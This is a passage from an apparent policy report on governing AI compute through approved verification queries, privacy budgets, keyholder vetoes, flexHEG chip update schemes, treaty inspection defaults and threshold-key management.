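A query can pass all six steps and still be unsafe because of what the recipients already know. Suppose five firms rent computing power at one site. An approved query returns the site's total for the quarter, 9.0 × 10^25 operations. A second approved query returns the total for every firm except X, which is 6.5 × 10^25. Neither answer alone reveals any one firm's use, but subtracting one from the other shows that X used 2.5 × 10^25.

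Checking each answer separately would not prevent this. *Governance and Operating Model*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech) on jointly analysing data held by several organisations, suggests requiring a minimum number of records behind a published figure. If the minimum were four firms, both totals would pass, since one covers five firms and the other four.

Rounding helps only a little. If the query rounds both totals to the nearest 10^25, the recipient gets 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25, and can still work out that X used between 1.0 and 3.0 × 10^25.

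The approval group therefore has to check each proposal against every earlier answer. For totals, a computer can do part of this work by treating each answer as an equation, with one unknown for each firm, and testing whether the equations together determine any of the unknowns. The check has to include answers sent to different recipients, because two governments could each receive one of the totals and compare them later. It also has to allow for what the firms already know. At a site with only two firms, either can subtract its own use from the total and learn the other's.

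### A privacy budget

Differential privacy offers a way to limit what all the answers reveal together. It adds random noise to each answer, so that nobody can be sure whether any one record affected it. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). For any two logs that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers S, the query must satisfy

P(answer in S with the first log) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S with the second log).

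When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a record can make any answer at most 10.5 per cent more likely. If a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain training run took place, one answer can raise this to at most 52.5 per cent.

If the query adds fresh noise each time, the probability of a series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 can therefore change the probability of the series by at most a factor of (e^0.1)^10, which is e^1.0. Under this basic composition rule, the ε values add, so ten queries at 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1.0. The rival's 50 per cent could rise to 73 per cent.

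A privacy budget is a limit on this sum. If the budget is 1.0 and each query has a privacy loss of 0.1, the tenth query is acceptable and the eleventh is not, even if their code is identical. Keyholders who review only the code cannot tell whether a query would exceed the budget, so they need a complete record of past queries and their privacy losses. Each run of a standing query also counts, so one that uses 0.1 every three months would use up the budget in two and a half years.

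The noise would make the answers to many verification queries useless. Its typical size is the largest change that one record can make to the answer, divided by ε. To hide whether a firm such as X was at the site at all, the noise would have to cover a change of 2.5 × 10^25 operations. At ε = 0.1, its typical size would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the site's actual total.

The method works much better for counts of many small items. If a site runs 50,000 jobs and the query counts those that used more than 100 chips, one job changes the count by at most 1, and the typical noise is only 10. However, the noise protects single jobs, not whole firms. If firm X ran 2,000 of the jobs, the limit for the firm would be 2,000 × 0.1 = 200, which is no protection. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* raises a related problem with AI evaluations, where organisations contribute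 different datasets and models, and nobody can consistently identify the individuals the noise should protect.

An exact answer that depends on a record has no finite ε, so it cannot fit in the budget. The group would have to keep one log of the budget used by noisy queries and another of exact answers, so that it could test what the exact answers reveal in combination.

Somebody also has to decide how large the budget should be, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. States that want to inspect a rival will prefer a large budget, and the developer under inspection a small one. The budget could be part of the approval rules, which need six approvals to change, so any two keyholders could block an increase. A reduction should need six as well, because cutting the budget to zero would end all noisy queries.

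The group must also decide whether and when the budget resets. Syed and colleagues point out a similar weakness in spending limits that reset every hour, which still allow losses to build up over many hours. An annual privacy budget of 1.0 would likewise permit a total privacy loss of 10 over ten years. Much of a training log may lose its value in that time, which could justify a new budget for new records but not for old ones.

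The machine needs to deduct a query's use from the budget before it releases the answer. Otherwise, two queries that arrive together could both use the last 0.1 of the budget. Syed and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard on a spending limit. They sent 64 simultaneous requests against a budget of 100 units, and the program stayed within the limit in all 20 trials.

### Help for keyholders with few experts

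States A and B could have dozens of engineers check a proposal. The civil-society bodies F and G might have one engineer each, and some of the smaller states in C might have none. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report written with Google's support, finds that policymakers still have limited knowledge of how developers build and test frontier AI models.

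Plain-language explanations can help people check a request before approving it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) reports a survey of 50 cryptocurrency wallet users, in which 78 per cent checked the amount before signing and 71 per cent checked the recipient, but few looked at technical details such as the expiry time. In a further study, 30 people looked at imitation signing screens, and 40 per cent said they would sign a fraudulent request, almost the same as the 43 per cent who would sign an ordinary spending request. Qin and Duan then built a program that translates requests into plain language. In a test with 128 people, those who used the program were better at spotting risky requests than those who saw the usual screen.

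These were ordinary users making quick decisions, whereas keyholders would have more time and more at stake. The translation program could also become a new target for attackers. If all seven keyholders relied on the same one, whoever controlled it could deceive them all, just as the altered website deceived Bybit's signers.

Even with good explanations, the smaller keyholders would need several kinds of support:

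- enough money to employ at least one engineer and to hire outside reviewers for difficult proposals;
- a minimum review period, which starts only when the proposer has supplied the code, build instructions and invented data;
- access to the full record of past queries and answers;
- the right to written replies from the query's author.

The organisers can also reduce the keyholders' work. GovTech recommends agreed templates for queries, with limits on the values that users may enter. Keyholders who have already reviewed a template can focus on what has changed, including the numbers. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes a simplified view of a proposed computation that shows non-technical people how it would affect their data before they vote. The main difficulties in that work were in interpretation and organisation rather than computing.

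Sharing technical staff would be cheaper, but it would make the keyholders less independent. Suppose each keyholder's reviewers have a 20 per cent chance of missing a hidden flaw, independently of the others, and the keyholder approves the query only if they miss it. The chance that at least five of the seven teams miss it is 0.5 per cent.

If C, D, F and G all rely on one office, the flawed query passes when that office and at least one of the other three keyholders miss the flaw. This has a 9.8 per cent chance of happening, about 20 times higher. With two offices, one for C and D and the other for F and G, the chance falls to 2.2 per cent. The 20 per cent miss rate is an assumption. Real reviewers would also tend to miss the same difficult flaws, but that makes a genuinely separate review more valuable.

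An office that advised four of the seven keyholders would also have great influence over the result without holding a key. The group could limit each office to advising two keyholders, the same limit as for suppliers and governments. Shared staff could still prepare explanations and test data for everyone, as long as each keyholder did its own rebuild and could hire a second reviewer.

Separate reviewers may be hard to find. Hurel and colleagues describe outside evaluation as a young field and name Apollo Research, METR, AVERI and Irregular among the organisations working in it. Several keyholders could hire the same firm, which might also work for the developers under inspection. Each keyholder should therefore disclose who advised it and who else pays that adviser.

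### Keeping a query secret from the developer

A developer that knows exactly what a query looks for can arrange its work to avoid it. If the query's limit on run size were secret, dividing a project into smaller runs to stay under it would be riskier for the developer.

*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives similar reasons for keeping tests of AI models private. Developers who see the questions may train their models on them, and developers who know the scoring method may aim for a high score instead of a safe model. The questions themselves can also be dangerous, for instance if they concern cyberattacks. A verification query would contain little dangerous knowledge, so the main reason to hide it would be to prevent evasion.

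But keeping the query secret has serious drawbacks. The developer knows its own log best, so it is the reviewer most likely to notice that a query misreads a field or reveals a trade secret. Without seeing the query, it would have to trust the keyholders on both points. Outside researchers could not look for mistakes either. A developer that controls the machine might also refuse to run a program it had never seen.

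In the seven-member group, keeping a query secret would also change who could approve it. To hide the query from developers in state A, the group would have to hide it from A's government and the industry body E. Unless A or E approved code they had not read, all five remaining keyholders would have to approve the query, so any one of them could block it.

A compromise would be to publish the code and the disclosure rule but hide one number, such as the limit. The keyholders who know the limit would join it to a long random number and publish the hash of the two together. If they hashed the limit alone, the developer could hash every plausible limit until it found a match. After a year the keyholders would reveal both numbers, and the developer could check that the limit had not changed.

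The developer would know from the start that each answer was a single yes or no, so it could work out the most that the query might reveal. But if the secret limit were below the published one, an honest developer could exceed it without breaking any rule, so a "yes" could justify further questions but not an accusation.

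## When a keyholder refuses

In the five-of-seven group, any three keyholders can block a change by refusing to approve it. The effect depends on the default rule, which sets what the system does without new approval. If the old query stays in force, refusing protects the existing arrangement. If the chips lock, refusing can shut down an industry, and the other keyholders may make large concessions to end the shutdown.

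### Four defaults

Suppose approval for the current query, which checks whether any training run exceeded 10^26 operations, expires on 30 June. C, D, F and G want to replace it with a query that lists the runs above 10^24 operations. A, B and E refuse. What happens on 1 July depends on the default the parties chose when they set up the system.

| Default | What happens on 1 July | Who gains from stalling |
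|---|---|---|
| Old queries continue | The yes-or-no query keeps running | A, B and E, who prefer it to the list |
| All queries stop | Nobody gets any answers | A developer with something to hide |
| The chips lock | AI training and services stop until the group agrees | Keyholders that lose little without AI chips, such as F and G |
| A restricted baseline applies | The chips run only small or previously approved jobs | Keyholders that want frontier AI to slow down |

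The first two defaults require control over only the queries. The other two require hardware that can disable AI chips, such as the flexHEG processor. A separate device that reads the developer's log could not disable the chips.

If the old queries stay in use after a refusal, A, B and E lose nothing by refusing the list. If the chips lock instead, refusing hurts A and B most, so they have a strong reason to accept the list or offer a compromise.

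Stopping all queries also lets fewer keyholders abolish one. If the current query has no expiry date, removing it takes five approvals. If it lapses unless five keyholders renew it, any three can abolish it by doing nothing. State A could never openly persuade five keyholders to stop inspecting its developers, but it might find two other keyholders willing to delay a renewal.

### The flexHEG update scheme

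Aarne and Petrie worked out an update scheme for flexHEG chips that combines several of these defaults:

1. Every approver signs each update to the rules. The approvers are a small set of major states or blocs.
2. The update states its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock inside the device measures it.
3. Before the time runs out, all the approvers can sign a new update, or a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
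4. If neither happens, the device locks, or falls back on a basic set of rules if it has one.

An update signed on 1 January would expire at the end of March. If the approvers were still arguing about its successor, a majority could extend it to the end of June.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that the approvers can repair faults quickly. Later versions could last longer, although rapid progress in AI might force the approvers to shorten the period again. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the hardware requirements. An owner who could slow the clock could keep an old update valid for longer than intended.

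Expiry is meant to make everyone install the latest rules. The alternative is to ask chip owners to attest to the version they are running and to threaten retaliation against those who fall behind. Even if devices can't go back to old versions, a state could delay installing a new one until the others had done so, and then be the only state able to break the new rules. Expiry shortens this delay but doesn't eliminate it. If the approvers sign a stricter update one month into a three-month lifetime, a state can keep the old rules for another two months.

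Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Interim Report* (2024) describes an earlier version of the scheme, which also used updates about every three months but had a k-of-n group sign them. Any chip could revert to a permanently approved basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. This option addressed a different worry, that regular compulsory updates would let the signers impose increasingly intrusive rules on chip owners.

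### The price of a signature

Without the extension in step 3, any approver could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could lead to "excessive concessions", and the approver that loses least from a lockdown is in the best position to demand them.

Suppose A, B and C are the only approvers and all three must sign. A lockdown costs A and B 10 each a month, because they have large AI industries, but costs C only 2. C refuses to sign unless A and B pay it or make a concession of equal value. All three expect a lockdown to last three months.

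In a lockdown, A and B would lose 60 between them and C would lose 6. Any payment below 60 therefore leaves A and B better off than a lockdown. By agreeing, the three could save 66 in total, or 22 each if they share the saving equally.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month lockdown | −30 | −30 | −6 |
| C signs in return for 16 | −8 | −8 | +16 |
| Gain from agreeing | 22 | 22 | 22 |

C receives 16 for a signature that costs it nothing. Its bargaining power comes from the difference in lockdown costs. If a lockdown cost each of the three parties 10 a month, an equal split of the saving would give C no payment.

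Now suppose that two approvers can extend the current update. A and B do so, and the chips keep running. C can still block a new rule, but the others then lose only what that rule is worth to them. If the rule is worth 1 a month to A, 1 to B and nothing to C, the same method over three months gives C a payment of 2 instead of 16.

The extension helps much less when the new rule is urgent. Suppose the rule fixes a fault that makes A and B lose 10 each a month but does not harm C. A three-month delay would make A and B lose 60 in total, so if the three split the benefit of avoiding that delay equally, C gets 20. This is more than C could get from a lockdown, because a lockdown would hurt C too.

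The equal split is a convenient assumption, and real bargaining would depend on patience, reputation and what else the parties could threaten. For example, A and B might respond with trade sanctions, which would make refusal less attractive to C. They might also refuse to pay the first time, even at a loss, to discourage C from trying again three months later.

### Secret extensions and colluding approvers

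If an extension needs only one signature, no single approver can cause a lockdown, but any approver can extend the old rules in secret. Suppose A, B and C all sign a stricter update after new evidence of danger. A also signs an extension of the old update and installs it only in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

Requiring more signatures makes a secret extension harder and a lockdown easier. With three approvers, the choices are as follows.

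| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals that cause a lockdown | Approvers needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

A majority of three is two, so two colluding approvers can do either. They can refuse both a new update and an extension, then make demands of the third approver. In the example, A and C could threaten B with a lockdown, though A would lose as much as B in a lockdown. With seven approvers and a majority of four, both schemes would need four colluders, which supports enlarging the group more than changing the threshold.

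Aarne and Petrie describe two further remedies for secret extensions. Chips could attest remotely to the version they have loaded, and block a return to an older one after an update. A state could evade this by claiming that chips in a secret data centre had gone missing in transit, since missing chips can't attest to anything.

The other remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs. The processor would not sign two updates or extensions with conflicting numbers or lifetimes. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. This works only if the approver never has a copy of the key outside the processor, but a state might not want to entrust its only signing key to a device that others helped to design.

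Secret extensions are less dangerous for verification queries than for rules on chips. A chip can follow an outdated rule without anyone outside the data centre noticing, but a query sends its answer to a recipient. If the group has replaced the yes-or-no query with the list, an inspector who receives another "no" will see the old query's hash in the attestation and can reject the answer. The hidden data centre remains a problem for both queries and chip rules.

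### A state that has escaped the rules

A refusal is most dangerous when the refusing state can evade the restrictions. Suppose A has secretly found a way to disable them on its own chips. If updates expire and nobody can extend them, A can refuse to sign and wait for everyone else's chips to lock. Its own chips would keep working, so A would have no reason to settle.

A majority extension prevents the lockdown but still leaves A ahead. The other states' chips remain under the old rules, which don't constrain A's chips. If the others discover the fault and write a repair, A can veto it. A can also veto any relaxation of the rules that would let the others catch up. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make states unwilling to accept binding rules on their chips.

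The approvers could remove A's veto over repairs by giving repairs a lower threshold. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different parties to approve different types of update. However, a file labelled as a repair could also contain a new restriction. A lower threshold would also help only with chips that A had not yet compromised, because a chip that no longer enforces the rules can fail to apply the repair.

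The other states might most need a way to release their own chips. A rule could lift everyone's restrictions if most approvers declared that one state had escaped, but a majority could then end the agreement with a false accusation. Without such a rule, the others would have to make new chips with no restrictions. Aarne and Petrie mention making new chips as a way to leave an agreement gradually, but it would probably be too slow for states trying to catch up.

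They conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because it monitors what states do and doesn't lock anyone's chips. If B found that A was cheating, it could stop complying immediately. Verification queries have this advantage as long as no lock accompanies them. In the seven-member group, A would also need two allies to block a repair to the query. B would still have to detect the cheating, and its response could restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

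### Fallback rules and ratchets

Aarne and Petrie call the fallback rules a baseline ruleset and compare them to a bill of rights, because no later vote can take away the computing the rules permit. The baseline could allow any job on a small enough group of chips with slow enough connections. This limit could match the computing power that criminals could get anyway from consumer hardware. The baseline could also allow particular jobs that the authorities have approved, such as running a model that tests have shown to be safe.

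This makes a refusal less costly for the others. Suppose the baseline lets A and B keep their existing AI services running, so an expired update costs each of them 4 a month instead of 10, and costs C 1 instead of 2. The total loss over three months is then 27, and splitting the saving equally gives C a payment of 6 instead of 16. If the baseline permits nearly everything except frontier research, the approvers may not need a separate way to extend updates. Aarne and Petrie expect such a baseline to be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices.

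For verification queries, the baseline could be a query that all the parties already accept, such as the yes-or-no question about 10^26 operations. It would keep running whatever happened in the negotiations, so no one could end inspection by stalling. But the limit becomes outdated as training grows more efficient, so a developer that wants less inspection can get it by waiting.

A ratchet, which lets the rules become only more permissive, needs no special mechanism. Aarne and Petrie point out that the chips only need to never force an update. Owners will then install a new version only if it gives them more options. This protects owners from abusive new rules and makes expiry unnecessary. But nobody can make owners install a repair, even when the first version fails to block something it should.

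Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which being unable to tighten the rules might matter less. After a serious accident, the parties might ban all jobs above a moderate size, then add exceptions for jobs they know are safe. The first restricted chips would go to data centres that run approved models. Research would move to the new chips after a pause, as the approvers allowed more kinds of work.

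When exceptions to a ban need every approver's consent, the most cautious approver can keep everyone under the stricter rule by blocking an exception. An ordinary unanimity rule instead favours the approver most tolerant of risk. The ban may still weaken without a vote as training methods improve.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Some proposals make the lockdown the main purpose of the system. Vitalik Buterin, in *d/acc* (2025), proposes AI chips that keep running only if they receive a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies must have no military affiliation. The scheme would apply to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices.

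The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. Buterin thinks a year of emergency preparation could be worth far more than a year of complacency. Until an emergency arises, the ability to pause would do developers little harm.

The signatures would not name a device, so the bodies would have to authorise every chip or none, and could not exempt a favoured army or shut down a single rival. Buterin considers this a major advantage over laws that order developers to stop, which he expects would tend to exempt the military. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week would create pressure against extending the scheme to ordinary computers.

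The bodies approve only the continued use of the chips, so they don't have to agree on what the rules should be. In flexHEG, an approver that dislikes a new rule can block it while the chips keep running under an extension. In Buterin's scheme, one body's refusal stops all the chips within a week. This is useful if the body has seen signs of a catastrophe, but a body that wants money or is under political pressure could do the same. An international body may also own no chips and lose nothing directly from a lockdown, which would put it in an even stronger position than C.

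Under the weekly deadline, a single missed signature causes a shutdown. If each of the three bodies independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14 per cent. A grace period of a few weeks would make accidental shutdowns much rarer, but a deliberate pause would take longer to take effect.

Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The same requirement would help with secret extensions in flexHEG, because the other approvers would see what A had signed. A chip that accepted only published extensions could still miss a newer update.

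Buterin would support the scheme only if he became convinced that legal liability for AI harms was not enough. He calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

### The case for vetoes

The simplest argument for a veto is that it protects against abuse, which is why Aarne and Petrie favoured requiring approvers to be unanimous. A state that can refuse an unfair rule doesn't need to define unfairness in advance.

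A more ambitious argument is that nobody should develop advanced AI without the consent of every major party, because all of them would bear the consequences if it went badly. Aarne and Petrie present this as a possible view without endorsing it. They suggest separating research chips from those that run existing services, so that a veto would stop research but hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models. They also note that some people may welcome the power to withhold approval as leverage, because it could force other approvers to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety measures.

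This argument holds only if the research chips stop when the rules expire. If the old rules stay in force after a refusal, development continues without the consent of the party that refused, so the veto gives that party no control over whether development goes ahead.

It is less clear that C would use this power to protect itself from dangerous AI. In the example, C gets 16 for signing whether the proposed update is safe or reckless, and it might demand a trade deal in return. Supporters could reply that C deserves compensation because it bears part of the risk from A's and B's research. But if C can sell its consent, its signature is poor evidence that the research is safe.

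The states with the most to lose from a lockdown would also have to agree to set up the arrangement. A and B would each gain the power to stop the other's research, which might be very valuable to whichever state was behind. They might still refuse to give C the same power.

The main reason to allow a veto over verification queries is to protect secrets, but A could also veto a query designed to catch its own developers. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a strong first query before anyone knows what it will find, and letting it continue unless the group votes to stop it. A could then block new intrusive queries but could not, on its own, end the inspection it had already accepted.

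### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Arms-control treaties differ over whether an inspection goes ahead when governments disagree. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can take part in the decision.

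The Council has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), a US research institute. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, because the required three-quarters is a share of all members, including those who abstain or stay away. If both states concerned have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection, so it proceeds if nine of them abstain or stay away.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. Preparations for an inspection stop unless at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council has 96 hours to decide. These rules come from the treaty text in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), a booklet from CTBTO, the organisation set up to prepare for the treaty.

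Suppose about half the members of each council support an inspection and half oppose it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection would go ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes and only about 20 members oppose it. Under the Test-Ban Treaty, it would not, because approving it takes 30 votes and only about 25 members support it.

The Test-Ban Treaty then changes the default from one stage of the inspection to the next.

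| Decision | What happens if the Council does not act | Votes needed to change this (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | No inspection | 30 |
| Continue after the inspectors' progress report | The inspection continues | 26 |
| Drill for evidence | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | It ends on time | 26 |
| Accept the inspectors' advice to stop early | It stops | 34 |

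An approval group could set its defaults in the same way. A new query would need five approvals, but it would renew automatically each year unless five keyholders voted to end it. Making its answers more detailed would again need five approvals. A state could then resist a more intrusive query but could not end an existing one by failing to vote.

No council has yet used the Test-Ban Treaty's voting rules on a real inspection request, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine have not ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The nine are the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Egypt and Israel. Any one of them can keep the treaty out of force, even though 179 states have joined it since its adoption in 1996.

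During this 30-year wait, the default has been to block only some of the treaty's verification. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, notes that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, but the treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations already operates. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An approval group might similarly start with a simple query while its members negotiate over a more intrusive one.

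A default that favours inspection has no effect unless someone requests an inspection. In April 2018 the United States led a missile attack on Syrian sites that it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites the arms-control specialist Paul Walker, who asked why a government with such specific intelligence about the sites had not requested a challenge inspection.

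### Refusing to answer an approved query

A keyholder's veto stops the group from sending a query to anyone, whereas an inspected developer that refuses an approved query withholds only its own answer, and the others know it has refused. Aarne and Petrie say that the user of a flexHEG chip would always know what a verification request would reveal and could decline it, for example because the request was illegal. In an agreement based on verification, other states could retaliate against a refusal, perhaps by withholding their own answers.

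A refusal can also be evidence that a developer has broken the limit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers have broken it. If 80 per cent of them refuse to answer, and 5 per cent of the honest developers refuse because they want to protect their secrets, there will be 80 refusals from cheats and 45 from honest developers. So 64 per cent of the developers who refuse will have broken the limit, compared with 10 per cent of all developers. If the query reveals so much that half the honest developers refuse, the 64 per cent falls to about 15 per cent. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence when the query is narrow, because honest developers have less reason to refuse.

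Both treaties allow the inspected state to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but neither lets it simply turn the inspectors away. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state must give inspectors access so they can establish the relevant facts, and the final report must assess how far it cooperated. The treaty text published by the CTBTO forbids a state from using its right to secrecy to conceal a violation. A state that restricts access must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied.

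A verification agreement could adopt the same approach. A developer that objected to the list of training runs might withhold the chip counts and instead let the enclave report whether runs close together in time totaled more than 10^26 operations. The rules would need a deadline for offering such an alternative, because otherwise a developer could keep negotiating until the information was out of date. After the deadline, the system would report "no answer" to every recipient.

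The agreement also has to specify the consequences of "no answer". If A's developers hold the keys to their own logs and face no consequences for refusing, A effectively has a veto over every query about them, whatever threshold the treaty sets.

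## Lost keys, new members and emergencies

Unlike a keyholder that refuses on purpose, one that has lost its key cannot decide to approve a change later. An approval group therefore needs ways to replace keys and members. It may also need a way to stop a faulty query before five of the seven keyholders have had time to review a repair.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, held an online election for seven posts. It used Helios, a voting system that encrypts the ballots and divides the decryption key among trustees. According to the association's announcement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), counting the votes required all three trustees so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. However, one trustee permanently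 lost his private key, so nobody could count the votes.

The association started a new election. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), any two of the three trustees would be able to decrypt the new ballots. heise online's *WTF* reports that the trustees would also have to follow a set procedure for handling their keys, and that Moti Yung, who had lost his key, resigned as a trustee.

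The new threshold made another lost result much less likely but removed the protection against two colluding trustees. Suppose each trustee has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its key and a separate 5 per cent chance of being willing to collude.

| Trustees needed | Chance of no result | Chance that enough trustees collude | Colluders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% | 3 |
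| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.4% | 0.05% | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 |

The move to two of three trustees made a lost result about 20 times less likely and collusion 58 times more likely. If the association had added a fourth trustee and kept the threshold at three, it could have survived one lost key, and reading the votes would still have taken three colluders. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested going further, to three of five.

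The association could ask its members to vote again, but if an approval group lost too many shares of a decryption key, its sealed lists of training runs would be permanently unreadable. Losing a signing key does less damage at first, because the current query keeps running. L2BEAT has proposed a test for rollups that checks whether their guarantees would hold even if their councils never acted again. A query with no expiry date would pass a similar test, but nobody could repair it once the signing key was lost.

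### Finding and replacing a lost key

In the seven-member group, a new query needs five approvals, but a change to the list of keyholders needs six. If the machine counts separate signatures, a group that loses two keys cannot replace either of them. Losing a third key would also stop it from approving new queries.

Lost keys accumulate if nobody checks for them. Suppose each keyholder has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its key. After ten years without replacements, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least two keys are missing. If the group checks every year and immediately replaces a single lost key, the chance that two are missing at the same time falls to about 8 per cent over the same ten years. Base has its council members sign a test message at regular intervals to show that they still control their keys.

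A threshold signature makes replacement easier because the other keyholders can rebuild a missing share without changing anything on the machine. In the small example, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 had shares of 11, 16 and 4 on the line f(x) = 6 + 5x, with all arithmetic modulo 17. If keyholder 2 loses its share, the other two can use the fact that the value of a line at 2 is the average of its values at 1 and 3:

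1. Keyholder 1 halves its share. Half of 11 is 14, because 2 × 14 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17.
2. Keyholder 3 halves its share of 4 and gets 2.
3. They agree on a random number, say 6. Keyholder 1 adds it to get 20, which is 3. Keyholder 3 subtracts it to get −4, which is 13.
4. They send 3 and 13 to keyholder 2, which adds them to get 16, its old share.

Without the random number, keyholder 2 could double what it received and learn the others' shares. In a five-of-seven scheme, any five of the other keyholders can rebuild one keyholder's share in much the same way.

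### Refreshing the shares

Someone else may have a missing key share, and rebuilding the same share would leave two copies of it. The keyholders can make the missing copy useless by refreshing all the shares. They add a random line that passes through the origin, which changes every share but not the secret. For example, adding 3x to 6 + 5x gives 6 + 8x, and the secret is still 6.

| | Keyholder 1 | Keyholder 2 | Keyholder 3 |
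|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Value of 3x | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| New share | 14 | 5 | 13 |

Keyholders 1 and 3 still have weights of 10 and 8, and their new shares give 10 × 14 + 8 × 13 = 244, which is 6 modulo 17. A thief who combined keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 3's new one would get 10 × 11 + 8 × 13 = 214, which is 10 modulo 17 instead of the secret, 6.

Each keyholder should pick its own line, and the 3x should be the sum of these lines, so that no single keyholder knows it. Anyone who knew the 3x could turn old shares into new ones. If the keyholders pick 9x, 4x and 7x, the total is 20x, which is 3x modulo 17. Each keyholder publishes commitments to its line, as in key generation, so the others can check that it passes through zero.

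Refreshing fails if a thief gets k shares between two refreshes, and it does not protect against former keyholders who kept their old shares. If keyholders 1 and 3 still have their old shares, 11 and 4, they can produce a valid signature at any time, because the public key on the machine has not changed. The group can order its members to delete old shares, but no member can prove that it kept no copy.

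This matters most when the group expels someone. Suppose it expels two hostile keyholders and refreshes the other shares. The two could still sign if they got three more old shares, either from members who had secretly kept theirs or from a stolen backup. To be safe, the group has to create a new key and install its public half on every device. Threshold signatures let a group keep one public key as its membership changes, but this is therefore useful only when the departing members are trustworthy. A machine that counts separate signatures also needs an update, but only to delete two public keys from its list.

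A device that misses the update will still accept the old key. Its attestation should include the public keys it trusts, so that recipients of its answers can reject it if it is out of date.

### From five of seven to six of nine

The group can add members and raise the threshold without changing the public key. In a small example, keyholders 1 and 3 of the original two-of-three scheme pass the secret to a new three-of-four group. Each multiplies its share by its weight. Keyholder 1 gets 110, which is 8 modulo 17, and keyholder 3 gets 32, which is 15 modulo 17. Each then splits its result using a random curve with an x² term, because the new threshold is three.

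| | Curve | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From keyholder 1 | 8 + x + 2x² | 11 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| From keyholder 3 | 15 + 3x + x² | 2 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| New share | 6 + 4x + 3x² | 13 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The secret is still 6, and the new shares restore it only when three members combine them. But any two of the original keyholders who kept their old shares can still sign by themselves. Similarly, five members of the old seven could ignore a new threshold of six. Rival states would probably want a fresh key, which they could introduce in four steps:

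1. The seven keyholders choose the two newcomers and agree on the new thresholds.
2. All nine create a new key together, and groups of six sign test messages to show that every share works.
3. Six of the original seven sign a package that replaces the old public key.
4. Each device loads the package, stops accepting the old key, and reports the change to all nine.

The newcomers take part in the test but don't vote on their own admission. If they could, five existing keyholders could reach six approvals with the vote of just one newcomer they had nominated.

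With the same 5 per cent risks, moving to six of nine keyholders would lower the chance of deadlock from 0.4 to 0.06 per cent and the chance of capture from 6 in a million to about 1 in a million. Blocking a query would take four keyholders instead of three, so states A and B and the industry body E could no longer do it without a fourth. Since any two keyholders can refuse the enlargement, A and B would probably insist on choosing one of the newcomers. The parties would also have to set a new threshold for later changes to the rules. If it were eight of nine, two keyholders could still block a change, but if it were seven of nine, blocking one would take three.

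A threshold key can also undermine the six-approval rule. Using the method in the table, any five keyholders can pass the query-signing key to a new group of their choice without the machine detecting it. A machine with a list of separate keys would detect each new member and could require six approvals.

Rollups have had trouble with changes of membership too. Optimism's token holders elect its security council, but L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) notes that the software does not enforce the result, so the sitting members have to sign to approve their replacements. Scroll's development team removed its council. The usual delay was seven days, but L2BEAT thought such a change needed at least 30 days and a token holder vote.

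### When a keyholder is dissolved, sanctioned or taken over

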